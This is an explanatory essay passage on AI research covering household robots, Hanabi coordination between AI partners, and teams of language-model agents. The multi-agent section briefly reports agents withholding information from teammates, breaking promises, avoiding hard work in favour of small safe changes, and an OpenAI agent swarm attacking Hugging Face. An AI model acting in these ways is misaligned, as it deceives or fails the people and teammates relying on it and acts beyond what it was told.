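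Many of these systems also have no sense of touch. π0.5 receives only images and the robot's position and speed, which makes it hard to tell whether a drawer is stuck or a cup is slipping. Touch may partly explain why DeepMind's humanoid was much better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, because a person screwing in a bulb feels when the thread catches. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 also learned from 5,000 hours of touch data, which helps different robots share what they have learned.

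Speed matters more in a home than in most tests of AI. A slow robot can fold towels overnight, but it can't stop a pan from boiling over. Parada acknowledged in July that DeepMind's robots still needed to move faster. Version 2.5 is 20% to 30% quicker, but it runs on remote servers, so each command is delayed.

### How good is good enough?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, listed housework among the things AI systems still could not do reliably. Later evidence supports that finding, although the systems have improved quickly. In about a year, the share of BEHAVIOR chores that a strong system could finish rose from about 11% to 45%, even though the later test had more chores and a stricter time limit. Few households would accept a robot that left more than half its chores unfinished, and real homes lack the 200 demonstrations of each chore that BEHAVIOR provides.

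Moravec's observation has therefore held up well. Language models can now solve research problems in mathematics, while robots still struggle with household chores that most adults do without thinking. But it looks less and less likely that robots need a fundamentally new idea to do these chores. They have improved by training in more varied homes, training for longer and recovering better from mistakes, none of which required a new theory of intelligence. The final stage may be slower. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% of errors to be hard to eliminate even in the repetitive factory work.

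### Does general intelligence need a body?

DeepMind calls its aim in robotics "physical AGI", which, according to Engadget, means a robot that can do anything a human can. If AGI has to match people at everything they do, that includes housework. The published lists of cognitive abilities mostly leave out physical skill, which is reasonable because a person who loses the ability to move does not become less intelligent.

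Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, which shows that people can keep their intelligence after losing movement. He had moved normally until adulthood, so children with spinal muscular atrophy who never learn to walk are a better example of intelligence developing without movement. They usually have normal intelligence, but unlike a language model trained on text, they can see, hear and feel, and they can ask someone to pass them a toy and watch what happens.

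Brooks's work inspired the case for embodiment, which holds that physical experience gives concepts their meaning. Someone who has carried shopping up the stairs knows what "heavy" means in a way that a definition can't convey. On this view, a machine without a body might use the word correctly in most sentences and still make odd mistakes about the physical world.

The robot experiments are some evidence against a strong version of this view. Pictures and text from the web helped π0.5 identify objects its robots had never handled, and GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, controlled a simulated robot better than a specialised model did on some chores. A robot can evidently learn much of what it needs to know from other people's descriptions and pictures. The low success rates for bags and dustpans suggest that the rest, including how hard to pull and when to let go, is more difficult to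 learn this way.

Neither result shows whether having a body improves a model's thinking about anything besides controlling that body. Black and colleagues measured how web data affected a robot's housework, but the argument from embodiment is that robot experience improves a model's other reasoning. A developer could test that claim by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them thousands of hours of robot experience, and asking both whether a badly stacked pile of plates will fall.

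## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs often settle who goes first without discussing it, but machines can get stuck on this kind of choice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Much of the research on such problems uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

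### Reading more into a hint

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one other player's hand. The team starts with eight hints and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. Under the official rules, the third card played out of order ends the game with a score of zero.

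*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 useful hints in a game, too few to reveal the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore have to consider why a partner gave a hint. Suppose the red stack is empty and a player is told only that one card is red. It could be any red card, but the partner probably gave the hint because the card can be played now, which would make it a 1.

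Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1, the red stack is empty, and Ana tells Carla that one of Carla's cards is a 2. Carla will assume it is the white 2 and play it. But Ben, who plays before Carla, can see that it is the red 2, which would fail. The only sensible explanation for Ana's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Carla can then play her 2, and the players have placed two cards using one hint. The move works only if Ben thinks about what Carla believes and what Ana expects him to work out.

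### Good scores with the wrong partner

In a cooperative game like Hanabi, the value of a strategy learned through self-play depends on the partner, whereas in chess such a strategy is useful against any opponent. Bard and colleagues trained agents by self-play for 20 billion turns, and the best averaged 22.73 in two-player games. When they paired separately trained agents, the scores dropped sharply, in many cases almost to zero.

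The agents had developed different codes. One used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play. Each code worked well for the agent that had trained with it.

A hand-written program called HatBot shows how efficient such a code can be. In a five-player game, it assigns each of the other four players a number from 0 to 7 that stands for a recommended move. If the numbers are 3, 0, 5 and 2, they add up to 10, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. HatBot has eight kinds of hint, one for each possible remainder, and it gives the one that stands for 2. The player whose number is 5 can see the other hands, works out that the other three numbers add up to 5, and concludes that their own number must be 5 to leave a remainder of 2. The other players work out their numbers the same way, so a single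 hint gives all four a recommended move. A related program averaged 24.89 points out of 25. However, a newcomer who didn't know the code would learn only the hint's literal meaning, such as that somebody has a red card.

### Ten levers

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together or agreeing on a strategy first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9.

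An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, say the fourth, and always scores 1 with its own copy. A separately trained agent has no reason to prefer the fourth. If both choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both choose the distinct lever, they score 0.9. Self-play would never find this solution, because partners who have trained together can score 1.

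Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training rule. The developer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important. Training then looks for the strategy that maximises:

*E_φ* [ *J*(*π₁*, *φ*(*π₂*)) ]

Here *J* is the expected score, *π₁* and *π₂* are the two players' strategies, and *φ* is a symmetry chosen at random. Relabelling turns the strategy "pull the fourth lever" into "pull any of the nine", which scores 1/9 on average, but leaves "pull the 0.9 lever" unchanged.

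In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours through its own random rearrangement. A code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" then fails, because the partner may see the red cards as green. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point:

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with other agents |
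|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and predicting cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced performance with familiar partners and greatly improved it with new ones. Making the agents predict whether their own cards were playable helped even more, probably because it led them to base their decisions on facts about the cards.

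### Where the rule fails

Rearranging colours removes only codes that depend on particular colours. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as arbitrary. Other-Play also has to be given a list of the symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding them is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of symmetries than relabelling provides.

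Ties between equally good plans are a deeper problem for Other-Play. Suppose two strangers try to pick the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds, and they happen to match in the first. Both could then repeat their choice, or both could switch. Either plan works if they share it, and relabelling the levers doesn't turn one into the other, so Other-Play has no way to choose. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that ties of this kind keep Other-Play from being optimal. A tie-breaking rule solves the mathematical problem but is itself an arbitrary convention. Most people would presumably repeat the choice that had worked.

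*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) builds conventions from literal meaning instead. At the first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, so a hint about red conveys almost nothing except which cards are red. At the second level, the agent assumes its partner was a first-level player and can consider why such a player would give that hint. Each later level likewise assumes a partner from the level below. Each level has only one best strategy given that assumption, so separately trained agents should arrive at the same one.

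### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot, counting points earned even if the game ended early. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random starting point. Playing well with unfamiliar but nearly identical bots is therefore weak evidence that a bot will play well with people.

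Because tests with people are slow, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners that imitate them. They trained networks on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. The average scores with these partners, counting lost games as zero, were:

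| Partner | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Another human-like agent | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |

Off-Belief Learning came close to the human-like agents without using any human games. People also like playing with such agents. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people rated several bots, and the Off-Belief agents were among the highest rated. How well a bot played with other bots was a poor predictor of its rating.

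*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much hints convey beyond their literal content. If the hints and visible cards leave eight possibilities for a card, and three of them can be played, the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. The "convention gap" is the average of these predicted failure rates minus the actual failure rate. In games between people, it was 26.2 percentage points. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card people chose failed 5.3% of the time, so they were evidently using more than the hints' literal content.

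The gap also depends on the partner. People took similar literal risks with three older bots, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with the bot that ignored intentions and only 14.4% of the time with one of the two that reasoned about intentions when choosing hints. Two participants made more than half of these plays, so the exact figures may not be typical. Among Off-Belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, so something like human interpretation can emerge without human examples.

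### Conventions learned from text

Language models are trained on human writing, including guides to Hanabi, so they might have learned the conventions that self-play agents lack. The results for DeepSeek-R1 give this idea limited support. The model scored zero in more than half of its two-player games, even after Dizdarević and colleagues described the conventions in its instructions. The description nearly doubled its average score, so the model either hadn't learned the conventions or didn't use them without the description. With three players, the description made little difference, and the model did better than every other method that used only the limited public data. Each result comes from only 100 games.

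*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 models under a more lenient rule that let teams keep their points after a third mistake. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Mixed teams avoided the collapse in scores seen when self-play agents were mixed. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and replacing one o4-mini with a Grok gave a score in between. These models had at least some common ground, but they also shared a harness, which models from different developers might not.

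Hayler and colleagues used much simpler games to find out where coordination breaks down. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for naming the animal correctly, loses 10 for a wrong answer, or gains half a point for stopping. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice signals with the light and Bob is equally likely to take it to mean cat or dog, his guess scores zero on average.

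Gemini 3 Pro chose "cat" as the natural meaning of a light, and GPT-5.2 chose "dog". Gemini had identified the choice as arbitrary but made it anyway. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information about the animal.

Shared language helped in some games. In one small card game, models wrote programs that matched A with 1 and C with 2, and these averaged 9.53 points when paired with programs by other models. A method that ignores names, such as Other-Play, would have to make the safe choice, which was worth 8. But players may follow other clues instead of names. When one lever was worth slightly more and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro chose the lever worth more and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow. Alphabetical order fails as a code if one partner reads the game in English and the other in German, where *Hund* (dog)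 comes before *Katze* (cat).

The same thing happened in a reduced version of Hanabi. Some human players follow the principle that every hinted card should eventually be played. Games often failed because the model receiving a hint assumed this principle and the model giving the hint did not. The models seem to have learned plenty of human conventions from text, but not how to tell which one a particular partner is using.

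### Is this separate from general reasoning?

Hanabi scores alone can't show how well a model reasons about what its partners are thinking, because the game also requires memory and counting. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and other models below 10. When four strong models had to keep track of the game themselves, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) compares models' game scores with separate scores for theory of mind, but even if the two match closely, the reason could be that stronger models are better at both.

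The cat-and-dog game needs hardly any memory or arithmetic, and general ability predicted success poorly. Qwen3-14B, a small model, usually removed the wall, while a much larger model from the same family did not. GPT-5.2 removed it about three quarters of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. More reasoning made some small models worse because it led them to rely on a convention that didn't exist, but it raised Claude Opus 5's rate from zero to 74%.

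Training a model on cooperative tasks can also make it better at cooperating without improving all its other abilities. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on rated Hanabi moves, and its success rate in a group guessing game rose from 61% to 73%, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. The benefits did extend beyond cooperation, since the model also became better at following events in long texts.

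These results suggest a partly separate skill, but not necessarily a missing component. When Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, every pair among four models from different developers removed the wall every time. The models could evidently reason about an unfamiliar partner when prompted. However, the instruction didn't raise their scores in the reduced Hanabi, and it made them too cautious in a ten-round version of the signalling game. A pair that guesses once and then sticks to whatever code the result reveals would average 90 points in that version. GPT-5.2, playing with its own copy, averaged 83 without the instruction but scored 50 with it, because it took the safe option in every round. Most work with colleagues resembles the ten-round game more than the single round, since an early misunderstanding is usually worth risking if both sides learn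 from it.

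## Teams of language-model agents

Every player in Hanabi depends on a partner, but most work can be done with or without a team. For example, a company can give a large programming job to one AI agent or divide it among many. Multiple agents can work at the same time, each with its own context window. But they have to tell each other what they find, and the rest of the team doesn't get any information that a message leaves out.

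### Three ways to organise a team

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a planned merger will raise a company's profits, and it has three agents, A, B and C.

In the simplest arrangement, all three agents get the whole question and work separately. Each writes a report, and a program merges the three, which might mean taking a majority vote or just joining the reports together. If A has misread a revenue of $300 million as $30 million and the program only joins the reports, the mistake goes straight into the final answer.

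Another arrangement adds a coordinator, which sends A to read the news, B to read the company's filings and C to study how the two businesses would fit together. When the reports come back, the coordinator can notice that A's revenue figure contradicts B's and ask A to check it. The coordinator then writes the answer, so the team depends heavily on its judgement.

In the third arrangement, the agents are equals. They draft answers, read each other's drafts, object, revise, and settle on one answer after a few rounds. B can challenge A's figure directly, but every agent uses part of its effort to read the others' drafts. Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also let the workers message each other.

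### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with these four kinds of team. The researchers, most of them at Google, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, giving 180 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. After Anthropic withdrew one of the models, they ran the other eight on two more benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. The prompts, tools and limit on total work were the same throughout. Because the members of a team shared that limit, each could do less than an agent working alone.

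The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it:

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Coordinator | Equals | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
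| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Financial questions divide well among agents because news, filings and operations are separate subjects. A single agent had to cover them in turn and could not study any thoroughly within its limits.

The Minecraft tasks can barely be split among agents. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and crafts the wall. The coordinator split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single step, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Exchanging messages used up effort that the third agent needed for planning.

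Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and arrangements. Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain. But Minecraft planning is above that threshold and also difficult to divide, and six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of a high single-agent success rate from that of a task being hard to divide. The office tasks are an exception to the threshold, because teams of equals did better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

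The percentages in the table follow correctly from the success rates in the paper, but some of the paper's other figures conflict. It gives the hybrid team's success rate on office tasks as about 62% in one place and 21% in another. Its summary of all six benchmarks gives single agents an average of 46.6%, which is the average for the first four (for all six it is about 45.5%). The paper also states that every arrangement used the same number of tokens, yet it reports about three times as many successes per token for single agents as for teams with a coordinator, though the two succeeded almost equally often. The arrangements probably had the same token limit but used different amounts. If so, the teams' losses are worse than they appear, because the teams used more tokens.

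### How errors spread

The study's most striking numbers describe how mistakes grow inside a team. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The last column below compares failure rates, calculated from the success rates in the paper's summary:

| Arrangement | Growth of errors in the records | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
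|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Equals | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 1.01 |

An independent team therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, rather than giving seventeen times as many wrong answers. The other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The paper reports a 10% to 30% increase in failed tasks. The first column also did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

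The order of the arrangements still makes sense, because independent agents have no other agent to catch their mistakes, while equals can challenge each other and a coordinator sees every report before it goes into the answer. Agents forgot something already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator. Coordination also causes errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone.

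### When another agent slows the team down

A simple model shows why a team can be too large. Suppose a job has a part that takes *S* minutes and can't be divided, and a part that takes one agent *D* minutes and divides evenly. Each agent after the first adds *c* minutes of communication. A team of *n* agents then takes:

*T* = *S* + *D*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)

One more agent on a team of *n* saves *D*/(*n*(*n* + 1)) minutes but adds *c* minutes. With *S* = 20, *D* = 100 and *c* = 4, the fifth agent saves 5 minutes and makes the team faster, but the sixth saves only 3.3 minutes and makes it slower.

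Members of a team of equals have to talk to each other more. A team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair needs a 4-minute conversation that holds up the whole team, the last term becomes 4*n*(*n* − 1)/2. This assumption is pessimistic because some conversations could happen at the same time.

| Agents | One report each to a coordinator | Every pair talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 min | 120 min |
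| 2 | 74 min | 74 min |
| 3 | 61 min | 65 min |
| 4 | 57 min | 69 min |
| 5 | 56 min | 80 min |
| 6 | 57 min | 97 min |
| 8 | 61 min | 145 min |

In a team of equals, adding a fourth agent slows the work, and eight agents take longer than one. The best team size depends on the job as well as the agents. If communication took 1 minute instead of 4, the best team with a coordinator would have ten agents and finish in 39 minutes. Even if communication took no time, no team could finish in less than 20 minutes. When *D* is close to zero, as in the Minecraft tasks, a single agent does better than a team.

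Experiments also find a best team size, but they don't always measure time. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. For most applications, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so the per-agent result doesn't show that teams of eight used the fewest tokens overall or finished fastest. The title refers to Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

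### What goes wrong between agents

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. The groups are failures between agents, failures to check the result, and failures caused by the system's design, such as unclear roles. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) names some of the 14 kinds, including ignoring another agent's input, withholding information, failing to ask about something unclear, and stopping too early.

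According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to remove all of these, because even a group of capable individuals can fail if it is badly organised. A benchmark from the following year can be used to test part of this prediction.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each task has two new features that are compatible but affect the same code. Two agents each build one feature in separate copies of the code. They can message each other but can't see each other's changes. A program then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

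Pairs did much worse than single agents. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, a drop of 42%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair, a drop of 45%. These figures differ from the paper's own averages, which are 30% in its summary and about 50% in its main text. In a small trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

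The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Their messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but had no significant effect on success.

### Ten messages and one wrong default

One failure from CooperBench shows how this can happen. Two agents each had to add a setting to a function in the Jinja2 library that groups items, such as users by city. One agent's setting controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different places, and by default they should count as the same. The other agent's setting reverses the order of the groups.

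Both settings belong in the same line of code, and the agents saw that their edits could conflict. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, about which lines each would edit and in what order. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both settings in its version. But its status message gave the wrong default for the first setting, so that "CA" and "ca" would count as different. The first agent had mentioned the right default but did not notice the discrepancy. One sentence giving the default and asking the partner to copy it exactly would have prevented the failure.

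Khatua and colleagues found that the agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent that had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. Another 32% came from agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. The researchers hypothesize that agents trained to distrust claims they can't verify may find it hard to rely on a partner's unseen work.

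Both members of a pair were copies of the same model, with the same habits but different information. The private conventions that ruin Hanabi games between strangers therefore can't explain these results.

### Better models or better organisation?

In May 2026 the benchmark's own website, CooperBench (2026), published new results with GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
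| Two equals sharing their code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead and a second member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and two equal agents had shrunk to 5 percentage points, from about 20 with GPT-5. A stronger model may explain some of this, but unlike the original pairs, these pairs could also see each other's code through Git, a tool for sharing changes. This access caused a new failure in 32% of tasks, in which the two agents copied from each other until both had the same version, often with one of the features missing.

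Organisation mattered, because a team using the same model beat a single agent when one member led. The lead built one feature, then merged the other member's work, fixed the conflicts and ran the tests. The shared task list and notepad also helped. In a smaller trial, passes fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48 without the list, and to 15 of 46 without the notepad.

This team was also slower than one agent. The lead typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the other member had finished, about as long as that member's whole job took. In the cost model, combining the features is indivisible work, and a single agent had very little of it. Most of the remaining failures also happened at this step, and in 87% of them the combined code was too broken for the tests to start.

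Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, later judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty. The earlier percentages are therefore unreliable, though comparisons on the same tasks should be less affected. Their system lets agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever any agent changes shared code, and software then enforces the rules. Two agents working as equals in this system passed 79.1% of the remaining 469 tasks. On 47 tasks where the same model also worked alone, the pair passed 28 and the single agent 26, a difference too small to count as an advantage.

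Their own larger experiment suggests that enforcing rules works better than only writing them down. Agents joining a project passed 25.4% of tests without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Agents can fail to follow a written rule, as they failed to keep their promises in CooperBench, but software enforcement does not depend on their memory or intentions.

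### Hundreds and thousands of agents

Developers of very large agent teams made a similar change. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first let agents of equal status choose tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file while using it, and many held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

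Cursor solved most of these problems by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which each carry out one task without communicating with other workers. Hundreds of agents could then work together for about a week and write a web browser with more than a million lines of code. In the cost model, this separation keeps *c* small because most pairs of agents never have to communicate.

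A newer version of Cursor's agent swarm rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual and passed every test, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The older version got stuck in its own conflicting edits on the same job. Two planners would still sometimes build the same idea in different places without knowing it, so Cursor made agents record design decisions in shared documents linked to the code.

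Good automatic tests can replace much of the conversation between agents, because an agent learns from a failed test that its work doesn't fit with the others'. In an Anthropic experiment, 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in two weeks for about $20,000. Nicholas Carlini, who led the experiment, credited progress to "extremely high-quality tests", according to The Hans India's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Build a C Compiler From Scratch*.

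OpenAI has concentrated on the models themselves. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with shared goals and tools for messaging each other. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being told to. In September the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Both cases show that large teams can work, but neither included a comparison with a single agent given the same computing power, so they don't show that large teams are efficient.

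Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models have removed particular failures. In simulated physical tasks, *CoCoBench* (2026) found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable, while one small model dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. So the steep decline with team size in the original CooperBench trial was probably a weakness of older models, at least for small teams. Self-organisation also seems to have improved greatly since Cursor's agents conflicted over a file.

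Other failures have outlasted several generations of models. Conflicting edits and duplicated designs became manageable mainly because developers changed the harness. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, November 2026) summarised a developer's advice that the software has to hint at remaining tasks, because models still often treat the work as finished and stop early. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could share information without losing anything and were instructed to maximise the group's income. Some capable models understood the task but still withheld information, and a small bonus for sharing changed their behaviour. Cemri and colleagues have therefore been largely right so far, although training models to work together may remove more failures than they expected.

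### A route to AGI or beyond it?

Khatua and colleagues call coordination a central bottleneck for teams of programming agents. They expect agents' lack of social intelligence to remain a fundamental barrier to using them as teammates until developers train for that skill. A stronger claim would be that AGI requires social intelligence.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places coordination after AGI. Its authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and including Shane Legg, describe four ways AI might go from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large organisations of people. In one, many AGIs work together, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. Human organisations need layers of managers because people exchange information slowly. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee,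 and copies of one model could share goals and pass on large amounts of information quickly.

The two positions are compatible. If AGI has to match people across the range of cognitive abilities, it has to be able to work with a colleague, since people can. But a single system can have that ability, so this doesn't imply that AGI has to be a team, any more than a person who works alone lacks general intelligence. In CooperBench's original test, one agent building both features did better than two agents building one each, so poor coordination held back the pair but didn't limit what the model could do alone.

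Teams could still help to reach AGI by making up for a weakness of single agents. Cursor attributes the success of its planners and workers mostly to smaller contexts, because a lone agent on a long job has to track both the overall goal and the current details, and tends to drift. A team used this way is close to being part of the harness. It helps only if the job can be divided, and the Minecraft results show that adding agents can worsen performance on long chains of dependent steps.

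Whether collectives of AGIs would become superintelligent depends partly on what they gain from specialising. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Specialisation frees time that a society can invest in further specialisation. Copies of one language model have the same training, so a "lawyer" and an "engineer" in a team often differ only in their instructions. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that today's teams gain mainly from working in parallel, and they leave open whether a group of near-identical models can achieve much more than that.
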